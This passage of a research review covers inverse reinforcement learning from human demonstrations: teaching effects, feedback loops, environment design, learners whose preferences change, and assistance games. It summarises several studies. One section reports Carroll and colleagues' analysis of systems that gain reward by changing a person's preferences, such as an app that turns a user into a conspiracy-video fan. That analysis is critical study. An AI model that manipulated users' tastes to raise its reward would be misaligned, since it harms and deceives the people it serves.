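The example depends on a second error. The learner starts by assuming that the two preferences are equally common, when twice as many people want the table. Model 2's mistake happens to compensate for this. With the right starting probabilities, Model 1 does better, 0.148 to 0.128. In the tile experiment all eight reward functions were equally common, so this error can't explain the failure there. A more likely cause is that a model can improve its predictions by capturing habits that have nothing to do with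 the reward.

Zhao and colleagues found similar results in a small pilot study, where plain MaxEnt IRL did better than a method that assumes the person is teaching. Teaching tends to help more in simulations. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), the researchers designed both the teacher and the learner. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a teacher that chose informative demonstrations and a learner built to benefit from them scored 0.62, while an ordinary pair scored 0.15. The score combines how often the learner identifies the goal with how often it reaches it.

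### Learners with limits of their own

Even a clear lesson can fail if the learner can't do what the teacher does. Suppose stars are worth 1 per step and plus signs 0.9, and the learner may spend at most one step in ten near a star. A teacher who ignores this limit stays at a star for all ten steps. The learner tries to match her feature counts of ten for stars and zero for plus signs. The closest it can get is one and zero, so it earns 1. If she had spent one step at the star and nine at the plus sign, the learner could have matched her exactly and earned 9.1.

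Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, studied this problem with learners that maximise causal entropy while trying to match the teacher's feature counts and avoid certain squares. They compared two algorithmic teachers, one that ignores the learner's restrictions and one that chooses demonstrations to suit them. The scores are the reward the learner earned afterwards, averaged over ten random grids.

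| Features the learner avoids | Teacher ignores them | Teacher allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The restricted learners gained a lot, but the unrestricted learner gained nothing, which seems to conflict with the benefit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found for MaxEnt IRL. The results probably differ because the learners had different tasks. Here, the learner received the average feature counts of the teacher's policy and then acted in the same grid, so copying an expert was enough. In the earlier experiment, the robot saw a single short trajectory and then had to act from a random starting point, so it had more to gain from a good teacher.

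The large gains also require a teacher who knows the learner's restrictions. Tschiatschek and colleagues note that without this knowledge or any feedback, a teacher generally can't do better than one who ignores the restrictions. They therefore designed teachers that watch what the learner does after each lesson and adjust the next one. In simulations, these teachers performed nearly as well as a fully informed one.

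### Lessons for real robots

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested whether a robot can help people teach it by saying what it doesn't understand. Their version of MaxEnt IRL gives each feature its own inverse temperature:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢfᵢ(τ)).

As with a single β, demonstrations reveal only the product βᵢθᵢ. If a person carries a mug past a laptop at widely varying distances, she may not care about the laptop (low θᵢ) or may not have been thinking about it (low βᵢ). The robot looks for features that vary unusually widely, names them and asks for more demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it assigns a high β to the named features in the new demonstrations and a low β to the others.

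Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. They knew they should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. The robot already had demonstrations that neglected one of these aims. It asked for three more demonstrations in one of three ways: with no guidance, after showing its current plan, or after naming the neglected feature. In the study, it always named the correct feature.

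| Request | How the robot read the new demonstrations | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | As ordinary | −0.018 |
| Showed its plan | As ordinary | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | As ordinary | −0.017 |
| Named the feature | As targeted | +0.021 |

The changes are small on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test trajectories. But the last two rows use the same demonstrations, which improved the learned reward only when the robot took account of what it had asked for. People who focused on the named feature paid less attention to the others, so those varied more. Ordinary MaxEnt IRL treats that variation as a sign that the person didn't care about those features. With the targeted interpretation applied to all three kinds of request, the differences between them were no longer significant, so most of the benefit came from how the robot interpreted the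 demonstrations.

In this study, taking a teacher literally was the more harmful mistake. The pedagogic robot in Milli and Dragan's test had to rely on a general model of how people teach, whereas this robot had asked for a specific lesson, and most participants reported giving it. Showing people the robot's plan was less useful than naming the feature, and people who saw the plan often misidentified what the robot had got wrong. Even so, five of the twelve participants preferred requests that showed the plan, as many as preferred hearing the feature named.

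Many people could also teach better than they do. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, used machine teaching, the study of which examples best help a given learner, to train novices to teach a robot a motor skill with only eight demonstrations. The training improved the robot's learning by 89 per cent on that skill and by 70 per cent on skills the novices had not practised teaching. The robot learned by reinforcement learning from demonstrations, so the figures may not apply to MaxEnt IRL.

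Good teaching also depends on knowing what the robot is learning, and people have to guess this from its behaviour. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot learned nothing and only followed a script or moved its gaze, but people still exaggerated their actions and changed their timing to suit it. In another study, the robot learned only after all the demonstrations were over. People who saw it move to a new position between demonstrations put more importance on varying them than people whose robot stayed still.

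## What happens when the learner's new plan changes the next demonstration?

When a person and a robot learner work together repeatedly, the learner updates its estimate of the person's reward after each episode and replans. Its new policy changes what the person can do, and therefore what she demonstrates, in the next episode. Attribution errors in one episode can then carry over into later ones, even if her reward and skill never change.

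### Two doors

Suppose a left door has a reward of 2 behind it and a right door has a reward of 1, and only the learner, a robot, can open them. The learner knows the two rewards but not which door hides which, and it considers both arrangements equally likely. In the first episode it happens to open only the right door. The person goes through it and collects 1.

A learner that treats her path as a free choice, with β = 1, expects her to go right with probability 0.73 if the right door is better and 0.27 if it is worse. It therefore becomes 73 per cent sure that the right door is better and again opens only that door, so she has to go right again. After five episodes the learner is 99.3 per cent sure. She keeps losing 1 per episode indefinitely, and more data makes the learner more confident.

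A learner that accounts for the closed door keeps its probability at 0.5, because she would have gone right in either case and her choice gives no information about the left door. If the learner opens both doors, one episode is enough to identify the better door when the person always picks it. Someone with β = 1 goes left only 73 per cent of the time, and the learner needs about six episodes on average to reach 95 per cent confidence in an answer.

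MaxEnt IRL can make the same correction. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) extends it to several environments by computing each trajectory's likelihood under the transition model of its own episode and summing the log-likelihoods. The gradient is then the sum over episodes of observed minus expected feature counts. When only the right door is open, the predicted probability that she goes right is 1 whatever the weights are, so the episode adds zero to the gradient. When both doors are open and the weights are equal, the predicted probability that she goes left is one half, so a trip to the left raises the weight for the left room.

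*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studied learners that are wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap packet, and a robot infers that she likes flashy packaging. The study simulated single demonstrations in four grid worlds, with several kinds of error about the available routes. Median regret was zero for every kind of error, because the error usually didn't change the robot's plan, but in a few cases regret was very high. The robots never replanned and then watched another demonstration, whereas in the two-door example the learner's plan recreates the conditions for its mistake in every episode.

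### Stable but not best

*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies this kind of feedback in general, for models that influence the data on which they are later retrained. Under certain conditions, retraining settles at a *performatively stable* point, where the model is the best one for the data it produces. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to policies that change their environment, and includes an experiment in which a second agent responds to each retrained policy. The paper proves that a regularised form of retraining converges if the environment changes smoothly with the policy. However, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a stable policy can still be suboptimal.

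The door example shows why. Suppose the learner can see how much reward she collects, so it can't misread her preferences, but it treats her behaviour as fixed. While she heads right, opening only the left door would earn nothing, so the learner keeps opening the right one. That gives her no reason to head left. Opening only the left door is just as stable once she heads left, and it earns twice as much. The learner's starting policy determines which door it ends up opening.

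### Designing the person's environment

Kleine Büning and colleagues let the learner choose policies based on what they will reveal about the person's reward. In their game, the learner commits to a policy before the person responds, so it in effect designs the environment in which she acts. After each episode, the learner observes either her entire policy or a single trajectory.

Each reply narrows the set of possible rewards, because the true reward must make every reply optimal in the environment where she gave it. An episode with only the right door open shows that the right room is at least as good as staying outside. An episode with both doors open shows that the left room is at least as good as the right one.

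Their main theorem is that there is an environment that reveals the reward up to scale and an added constant. It assumes that the person replies optimally and that the learner's policies can produce any transition probabilities. The idea of the proof is to offer her gambles between which she is indifferent.

Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, have rewards a = 0, b = 1 and c = 3. In every room, a default action leads to each of the three rooms with probability 1/3. The alternative action depends on which room the person is in.

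| Current room | Chances of A, B and C under the alternative | What choosing the default implies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/9, 6/9, 2/9 | 2a + c ≥ 3b |
| B | 5/9, 0, 4/9 | 3b ≥ 2a + c |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | b + c ≥ 2a |

The default is an optimal choice in all three rooms. If she always takes it, the conditions from rooms A and B can both hold only if 3b = 2a + c, which puts B's reward exactly a third of the way from A's to C's. The condition from room C then shows that C is at least as good as A. Every reward that passes is therefore a constant plus a multiple of 0, 1 and 3. (A multiple of zero also passes, as it always does with an optimal demonstrator.)

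This is less useful than it sounds, because the learner must already know the rewards to design the gambles. The person also has to break two exact ties in favour of the default, and someone who makes even small mistakes would sometimes choose differently. Kleine Büning and colleagues' more practical conclusion is that a learner with this much power can test any guess about the reward in one episode. But they call this assumption about its power very strong, and a robot that opens doors can't send someone to a random room.

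Mistakes can also help the learner. As with the cup, if the learner knows β, how often she picks the worse door shows how strongly she prefers the better one. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower replies. If the leader has m actions and can observe the exact probabilities of the replies, m well-chosen strategies are enough to infer the follower's preferences, however many actions the follower has. With a perfectly rational follower, earlier methods need exponentially many replies in the worst case.

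Even then, the leader can't learn from the follower's replies how much she likes each of its actions in itself, regardless of how she replies to it. A leader with its own aims doesn't need this information, but a robot meant to serve the follower may need it.

### Learning while helping

Kleine Büning and colleagues also propose an algorithm for learners with ordinary powers:

1. Commit to a policy and observe the person's full reply.
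2. Add the conditions that this reply places on the reward.
3. Pick a reward at random from those at the corners of the remaining set.
4. Compute the best joint policy for that reward and commit to the learner's half of it.

They prove that the average regret per episode goes to zero under three conditions. The person must reply optimally, she must break ties at random, and whenever the plan for a wrong reward would lose true reward, she must have an optimal reply that would be suboptimal under that wrong reward. Each plan that loses true reward then has some chance of ruling out the reward it was based on, along with a region of similar rewards, so the learner eventually runs out of wrong rewards to try. The proof gives no bound on how long this takes.

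The two doors violate the condition. Suppose the algorithm picks a wrong reward, under which the right room is better, and opens only the right door. This loses 1, but she goes right, as the wrong reward predicts. The algorithm picks a new reward each time, so it doesn't get stuck at the right door. But if it always opens only the door it currently favours, it opens the wrong one half the time, and the average loss stays at 0.5. Opening both doors would be equally good under the wrong reward, so leaving doors open whenever this does no harm would fix the problem.

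### The maze experiment

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested their approach on a 7 × 7 grid where a simulated person moves a cart and the learner controls the doors between squares. At each step, the learner unlocks two of the four doors around the cart. The person then tries to move the cart, which works with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the cart moves to a random neighbouring square. Three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, disappear once collected. The 49 positions and eight combinations of remaining rewards give 392 states. The researchers also used randomly generated problems with 200 states.

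In one version, the person replied optimally and the learner observed her whole policy. The baseline was maximum-margin IRL, which was given only her reply to one randomly chosen policy. In the other version, she acted with an inverse temperature of 10, which the learner wasn't given, and the learner observed only trajectories. The learner and the baseline both used Bayesian IRL, which computes a probability for each possible reward, but the baseline's trajectories all came from her replies to the same initial policy.

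In both versions, the interactive learner's regret fell as it tried new policies and ended well below that of the Bayesian baseline. The baseline also improved with more trajectories under the fixed policy, but by much less. The results are averages over only five runs for the optimal person and ten for the noisy one.

These results are good evidence that varied policies make demonstrations more informative. We can learn little from them about how much damage feedback does, because the baselines knew which doors had been locked and never replanned between demonstrations. A learner that mistook locked doors for doors the person chose not to use would be a more relevant comparison, and so would MaxEnt IRL, which the study doesn't include. Feedback may also do less damage in the maze than in the two-door example, because the learner always has to unlock two doors and so usually leaves the person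 some choice.

The environment design paper comes closer to MaxEnt IRL because it uses adversarial IRL, a neural-network relative, and it lets the learner choose where the walls go. In a maze with continuous movement, rewards learned from chosen layouts scored 71 in new layouts, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 matches the demonstrator. Rewards learned from random layouts scored 53, and those from a single layout scored 52. But in two of three simulated-robot tasks, random environments did slightly better than chosen ones in the final tests, and in the third, copying the demonstrator beat every method that learned a reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found that adversarial IRL and other MaxEnt methods gave unstable results. The demonstrators were again simulated.

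### Helping someone who makes mistakes

A learner that knows the reward still has to allow for the person's mistakes. Suppose the person can take a reward of 3 now or enter a room where the learner will give her either 1 or nothing. With β = 1, she earns 2.76 on average if the learner commits to giving 1, and 2.86 if it commits to giving nothing, because she is less likely to enter the room by mistake when it offers nothing. Once she is in the room, though, giving her 1 is better. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, for this reason, there may be no single policy that is best from every state.

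Standard planning methods rely on such a policy, so the researchers used an approximation that predicts the person's mistakes. It earned more reward than a planner designed for perfect replies. The advantage was largest when the person made many mistakes and almost disappeared at β = 20.

For the two doors, this creates a new version of the trap. With both doors open, someone with β = 1 earns 1.73 on average. If the learner is sure that left is better, it can raise this to 2 by closing the right door, but it then learns nothing more from her behaviour. A learner that closes a door as soon as it is 95 per cent sure the other is better will close the better door about one time in twenty and never discover the mistake.

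### Does she know that the door is open?

So far, the person has known the learner's policy before she acts. In a real building she may have to guess it from experience. Suppose walking to a locked door uses up the whole episode. She will try the left door only if she thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to be open, since otherwise the certain reward of 1 on the right is at least as good. After months of finding the left door locked, she may keep going right even when both doors are open. A learner that assumes she knows about the change will infer that she prefers the right room, so opening both doors no longer reliably shows which room she prefers.

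*Responding to Promises* (2024) studies followers who consider a leader's past strategies as well as the one it has just announced. It also describes earlier work on followers who deliberately mislead a leader that is trying to learn about them. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave to future work the case where the person sees only the learner's actions. In the door example, the robot could tell her that both doors are open, but a complicated policy is much harder to explain.

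### The cost of being probed

Opening both doors had no downside, but experiments on a person usually have one. Suppose opening the second door delays her enough to reduce her reward by 0.3, and the learner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that left is better. If she always picks the better door, opening both gains 0.2 on average in that episode, so a learner that plans one episode at a time won't open the second door. With two episodes left, she can benefit from the answer twice, so the expected gain is 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 lost to the delay.

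Kleine Büning and colleagues score every policy that the learner actually plays, so their regret includes the reward that the person loses during such experiments. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) designed a leader that balances learning about a noisy follower against its own losses. In their simulations, the leader reached its best strategy sooner when it explored actively, but its objective doesn't penalize making the follower worse off along the way.

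Informative experiments can be bad for the person giving demonstrations. Villin and colleagues' learner often chose mazes in which she couldn't reach any goal. The method in the environment design paper chooses the maze where acting on the current reward estimate is likely to lose the most reward. This tends to avoid unsolvable mazes, because they contain no reward to lose. When Villin and colleagues compared the two methods on their unevenly varied environments, their own learner had a worst regret of about 0.126 in new environments, against 0.165 for the other. Some of that improvement may depend on giving people pointless tasks, and counting demonstrations doesn't capture what each one was like for the person.

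The demonstrator's time also matters. In simulations of a person working with a robot, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that well-chosen queries would save 18.2 hours of experiments compared with random ones. But one standard way of choosing informative queries did worse than random selection on the easiest comparisons. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an earlier rule for choosing demonstrations can prevent learning altogether, and offers a rule with a proven bound on how many demonstrations a learner needs. According to *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), some methods also account for the person's effort and the time she spends recovering from failures, or ask for whole episodes so that she switches tasks less often. Most methods ignore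 how the robot's requests change the way she teaches.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) compares two ways of using a person's time. If the learner may set any task, it can find her reward for every state by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In each state, she either stays or moves to a reference state worth zero, and the learner adds a known bonus for staying. Her choice shows whether her own reward for that state is above or below a threshold, which the learner adjusts for the next task. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find them all to within 0.01.

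In the other arrangement, the learner can't choose the tasks. It proposes a plan for each one, and the person demonstrates only if the plan is clearly worse than what she would have done. With d features and a tolerance of ε, the number of corrections grows no faster than d² log(d/ε). This would get the robot out of the two-door trap immediately, because a person who knows what is behind the left door would object to a plan that opens only the right one and show the robot what to do instead. She has to check every plan, though she no longer has to take part in experiments.

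## What if the person is still learning, or comes to want something else?

MaxEnt IRL treats all of a person's demonstrations as samples from one distribution, with the same reward weights, inverse temperature and transition model throughout. If a door opens or closes between episodes, the algorithm can correct for the change when its input includes the door's state. A change in the person is harder to correct for because the algorithm can't observe it.

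Suppose a person chooses between A and B a hundred times. She picks A in 50 per cent of the first 50 trials and in 90 per cent of the last 50. Overall she picks A 70 per cent of the time, so with β = 1 MaxEnt IRL infers a preference for A of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The last 50 trials alone give ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. If A later comes with a penalty of 1, a system that has inferred 0.85 will choose B for her. By the later estimate, she will then get 1.20 less reward each time than she would from A.

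Pooling the trials also makes the learner overconfident. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.4 to 1.3, well short of 2.20. The learner could easily detect a change, since a model with a separate probability for each half makes the data about 26,000 times as probable. But the choices don't show what changed, because at least three explanations fit them equally well.

| What changed | Her preference for A | Assumption that fails |
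|---|---|---|
| Skill or knowledge | 2.20 throughout, but at first she couldn't tell the options apart | One inverse temperature fits every trial |
| Beliefs about the learner | 2.20 throughout, but at first she thought the robot would ignore her choice | She plans with the same transition model as the learner |
| Preferences | 0 at first, 2.20 later | One set of reward weights fits every trial |

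If her skill grew, she will probably keep choosing A. If her beliefs changed, she may go back to choosing at random when she meets a new robot. If her preferences changed, they may change again, and the learner has to decide whether her earlier preferences still count.

### Waiting for her to improve

The simplest response to growing skill is to keep watching. If she goes on picking A 90 per cent of the time for another 900 trials, the pooled estimate rises to 1.99. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the demonstrator follows a soft policy based on her current estimate of the rewards, and that the total error in her estimates grows more slowly than the number of steps. If a learner converts her overall choice frequencies into rewards, its average error then shrinks towards zero. The learner has to know β, and the guarantee is weaker if she picks some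 actions very rarely.

Much less follows from the weaker assumption that the average reward she loses per step goes to zero. Someone who always picks the best action satisfies this assumption, but we can't tell from her choices how strongly she prefers that action. The learner can still act well by copying her most recent choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, the learner's total loss is at most 1 more than hers. These results are purely theoretical.

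### Help that stops her learning

Waiting works only if the person keeps learning, and a robot that helps her can stop her from learning. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a repeated choice among several options, or "arms", whose average rewards the person doesn't know. In each round she requests an arm. The robot sees her request and pulls either that arm or another one. She then sees the reward, but the robot never does.

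Suppose a commuter knows that her usual route gets her to work on time on half of all days. She doesn't know that a new route would do so on 80 per cent of days. She asks for the new route on the first day, and after that for whichever route has the better record. A driverless car takes the route she has requested most often, with ties going to the latest request. There is a 20 per cent chance that the new route makes her late on the first day. If it does, she asks for the usual route every day from then on, and the car never takes the new one again.

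Chan and colleagues prove that the car's rule can fail permanently with someone who is still learning, though it would work well for someone who already knew both routes and occasionally asked for the wrong one. A better robot tries every arm now and then, but less and less often, and otherwise follows the person's most frequent request. It eventually finds the best arm if the person most often requests the one with the best record.

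Chan and colleagues then simulated people with various learning strategies, using four arms and 50 rounds. They trained a separate neural network to assist each type of person, and another to assist someone who already knows the rewards and occasionally makes mistakes. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward compared with no help.

| How the person learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes she already knows |
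|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the arm with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks arms in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of human choices | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In experiments with simulated people, ignoring the person's learning did harm in four cases out of five. The exception complicates the argument because it is the only one of the five strategies that researchers have used to model how people behave in such tasks. Even in that case, the right model of learning nearly doubled the benefit. But the wrong model can also do harm. A robot trained for the third kind of person reduced the reward of the first kind by 2.18.

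The best learners were not the easiest people to help. Someone who switches arms after every loss never settles on the best arm, but the robot can tell from each request whether the last pull won. With help, such a person had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

### Using the improvement as evidence

An improving demonstrator also provides information that an expert doesn't, because her changes show what she is trying to achieve. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, infer a reward from two successive policies, π₁ and π₂. They assume that the demonstrator works out how good each action would be if she carried on with her old policy afterwards, then shifts towards the better ones:

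π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ₁(s, a)),

where Q₁ is the soft Q-value under π₁.

Suppose a beginner can eat a ready meal, worth 3, or cook. If she cooks, she chooses between a recipe worth 4 and one worth 0. At first she picks recipes at random, so cooking has a soft value of 2.69, including the entropy bonus. After one improvement with β = 1, she picks the good recipe 98 per cent of the time. But she cooks on only 42 per cent of days, because she still decides whether to cook using the old value of 2.69.

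MaxEnt IRL with causal entropy would treat the new policy as that of a noisy expert whose behavior has settled. It would correctly infer that the good recipe is worth 4 more than the bad one. But it would value the ready meal at about 4.3, more than the good recipe, because she usually chooses the ready meal despite cooking so well. A method that also uses the old policy can calculate that cooking was worth only 2.69 to her when she made her decision, so it correctly values the ready meal at 3.

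In general, the inferred reward is

r(s, a) = (1/β) (ln π₂(a|s) + γE[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)]),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities in the next state. This recovers the true reward up to shaping. Without the second term, it would be the log π reward that fits any policy.

On a small grid, the demonstrator started with random moves, which scored −19.7, and reached 0.72 after one improvement. From these two policies, Jacq and colleagues recovered a reward whose best policy scored 5.68, the highest possible. When the learner saw only samples of behaviour, it outscored three of four demonstrators, each of which improved in a different way. The fourth used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and scored 3.99 to the learner's 3.65.

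Jacq and colleagues also tested four simulated robots, scoring the learner on a scale where 0 is the demonstrator's first observed policy and 1 is its last. The learner scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of them, but −0.99 on the fourth, a one-legged hopper. The hopper often fell over early in training, and the researchers suspect the learner inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

Real learners sometimes get worse before they get better. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore assume only that each change in the demonstrator's policy points in the direction that would raise her expected reward fastest. The method finds the reward weights that best explain the observed changes. Suppose her policy has one parameter, x, and she picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If A gives her d more reward than the alternative,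 her expected reward rises at a rate of 0.25d per unit of x when x = 0. If x then moves to 0.4, which raises her probability of picking A from 50 to about 60 per cent, a step size of 1 implies that d = 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. If the step size is unknown, we can't tell a fast learner with a weak preference from a slow one with a strong preference.

In a grid world, this method recovered the reward weights of all four kinds of demonstrator that Ramponi and colleagues tried, including three that did not follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the demonstrator that did follow the gradient. Ramponi and colleagues' method also succeeded on the hopper, but the comparison was uneven because their method only had to weigh two well-chosen features, the distance moved and the size of the action, while Jacq and colleagues' method had to learn a reward with a neural network.

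All of these demonstrators were programs. Those that controlled the simulated robots kept their policy fixed while collecting each batch of data, and Jacq and colleagues say this made the successive policies easier to infer. A person's policy may change a little after every attempt, with no clear boundary between one policy and the next.

### Estimating skill and reward together

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) describes a robot that infers a person's skill along with their reward. The robot assigns a probability to each combination of reward weights and inverse temperature β, and uses the causal entropy model to update these probabilities after each demonstration. The main tests fix the total size of the weights so that their scale can be separated from β.

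Simulated people steered a robot across five maps with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. In 300 tests of 20 trips each, estimating a person's preferences and skill together was generally more accurate than assuming one and estimating the other. But the researchers had deliberately made the assumed values wrong, for example by treating a novice as an expert. The candidate values in this comparison also always included the true ones, and accuracy fell when the true ones were left out. After 20 trips the method could recognise novices but couldn't tell how inexperienced they were, though doubling the number of trips helped.

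The method assumes that skill stays constant during the demonstrations. For the person choosing between A and B, a learner could fit one reward but a separate β for each half. The first half would get a β of zero and so have no effect on the reward. With β = 1 for the second half, the learner would infer 2.20. This is correct if her skill grew or she came to trust the robot. If her preferences changed, it is correct only for what she wants now.

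### People who adapt to the robot

People also change their behaviour as they find out what a robot will do. Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table, which they can turn in either direction. She values turning it her way at 3 and the robot's way at 2, and gets nothing if they never agree. She should insist only if she thinks the robot is more than two-thirds likely to give in. If the robot keeps to its own direction for a few steps, she may turn the table its way, and a learner could wrongly infer that she prefers that direction.

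The robot in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) uses this kind of adaptation. It starts with the direction its designers consider better because that leaves its sensors facing the door. It assumes that each person has a fixed "adaptability", the probability that she switches to the robot's recent strategy instead of keeping her own. Whenever they disagree, the table stays still and the robot updates its estimate of her adaptability. If she seems unwilling to adapt, the robot switches to her strategy.

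The researchers tested this online, with video clips of the robot, and analysed data from 69 people who had initially chosen the other direction. Of those who worked with the adaptive robot, 57 per cent ended up turning the table its way, compared with 26 per cent of those who worked with a robot that learned people's preferences by switching roles with them (p = 0.036). People trusted the adaptive robot more than one that never switched to their direction (p = 0.048), but they were not significantly more satisfied with it.

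These people probably didn't feel strongly about the direction. The researchers started the table at an angle that made the worse direction look closer, so that more people would choose it. Some of those who switched may have learned that the robot's way was better rather than given in, but the table ends up in the same position either way.

The robot also needs a good estimate of how far back people remember. In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot used a model in which people considered only the previous step. In 23 per cent of cases, the robot and the person kept switching directions, like pedestrians trying to pass each other, and the robot wrongly treated the person's return to her original plan as willingness to adapt. A model with a three-step memory worked better.

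In a follow-up with 58 people, those who hadn't adapted when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when they met the robot in a corridor. This suggests that adaptability is partly a trait that a learner could estimate in one task and use in another. Another follow-up, with 43 people, did not support the idea that stubborn people come to trust an adaptive robot and then become more flexible.

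*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview of related experiments, reports that mutual adaptation also improved performance in shared control and social navigation, and that people trusted the mutually adapting robots about as much as robots that only adapt to the person. Many studies in this area are small. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of the field, includes studies with 7 and 36 participants as well as the one with 69.

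### When the learner can change what people want

The table-carrying robot was built to influence people towards a goal that its designers chose. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that a learner may influence people even if nobody intends it to. If a system plans to maximise the reward a person will experience, her tastes are part of the environment that its actions can change, so it can increase that reward by making her easier to please.

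In a version of one of their examples with simpler numbers, an app can either leave a person to her usual cookery videos, which she rates at 1 each, or show her conspiracy videos, which she rates at −1. After one conspiracy video, she would become a fan and rate conspiracy videos at 3 and cookery videos at 0. Ten cookery videos would total 10. Ten conspiracy videos would total 26, with −1 for the first and 3 for each of the other nine.

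Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally when a preference change is permanent. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than any she could get without it, a planner that looks far enough ahead will always cause the change. A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait attracts attention now but loses the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted planner would choose it.

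They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose preferences count: the person's now, earlier, later, or as they might have been.

| Preferences that count | Does the app show conspiracy videos? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Yes, 26 against 10 | Rewards the app for making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Yes, 30 against 10 | Ignores what she wanted before the change |
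| Hers at the start | No | Holds her to wishes that she might have outgrown |
| Those she would have developed without the app | No | Doesn't let the app help her to develop better ones |
| Hers at each moment, if the app doesn't alter how they develop | No | May leave the app with almost nothing it can do |
| Hers now, for the next step only | No | Prevents planning ahead and can still favour clickbait |
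| One "correct" set, fixed in advance | Depends on the set | Somebody has to decide which preferences are correct |
| All those she could come to have, none of which may be worse served than if the app did nothing | No | Often permits only doing nothing |

A learner that infers a reward from early demonstrations and then plans with it comes closest to using the person's initial preferences. The planner gains nothing from making her easier to please, but it can still change her. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. Learning the reward again later doesn't always help. If the app has already made someone a fan of conspiracy videos, her new demonstrations will show a preference for more of them.

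The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows all the preferences a person could have and how its actions would change them, which a real learner would have to infer.

Even with that knowledge, the ratings alone don't determine what the system should do. Suppose the videos were piano lessons, which the person dislikes at first but would come to love. All the ratings could stay the same, yet many people would now want the app to show the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, unless they restrict the system to actions that every version of the person would endorse.

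## Which methods model the person's adaptation, and what do they cost?

MaxEnt IRL explains a person's actions by her reward and what will happen next. When she works with a robot that is learning from her, her actions also depend on how she expects it to react. Some methods model this by solving the assistance game, in which the person and robot share a reward that only she knows. Others infer rewards from records of several agents interacting, assuming that each was responding to the others.

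### Turning two players into one

Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and a robot will make the drink after she acts. She can fetch a mug, which is worth 0.2 whichever drink she wants, or tap the coffee tin, which is worth nothing in itself. Getting the right drink is worth 1.

If she ignores the robot, she always fetches the mug. The robot then has to guess which drink she wants, and the pair earns 0.7 on average. They do better if she taps the tin when she wants coffee and the robot infers that she wants tea when she fetches the mug. They then earn 1.2 when she wants tea and 1 when she wants coffee, or 1.1 on average.

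Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find such pairs of policies by replacing the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both of them see (Theorem 1). At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a decision rule, such as "tap the tin if you want coffee, otherwise fetch the mug". The person applies the rule to her private wish, and the coordinator learns about the wish from what she does. This turns the two-player problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for one agent that can't see the full state.

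The POMDP has one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a reward. In most games with private information, the coordinator must also track everything each player has seen in private. Here the reward is the only private information, and the person knows it from the start, so the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its probabilities for each reward.

However, the number of decision rules grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. With four actions and 20 possible rewards, the person has 4²⁰ possible rules, or about a trillion, at every step.

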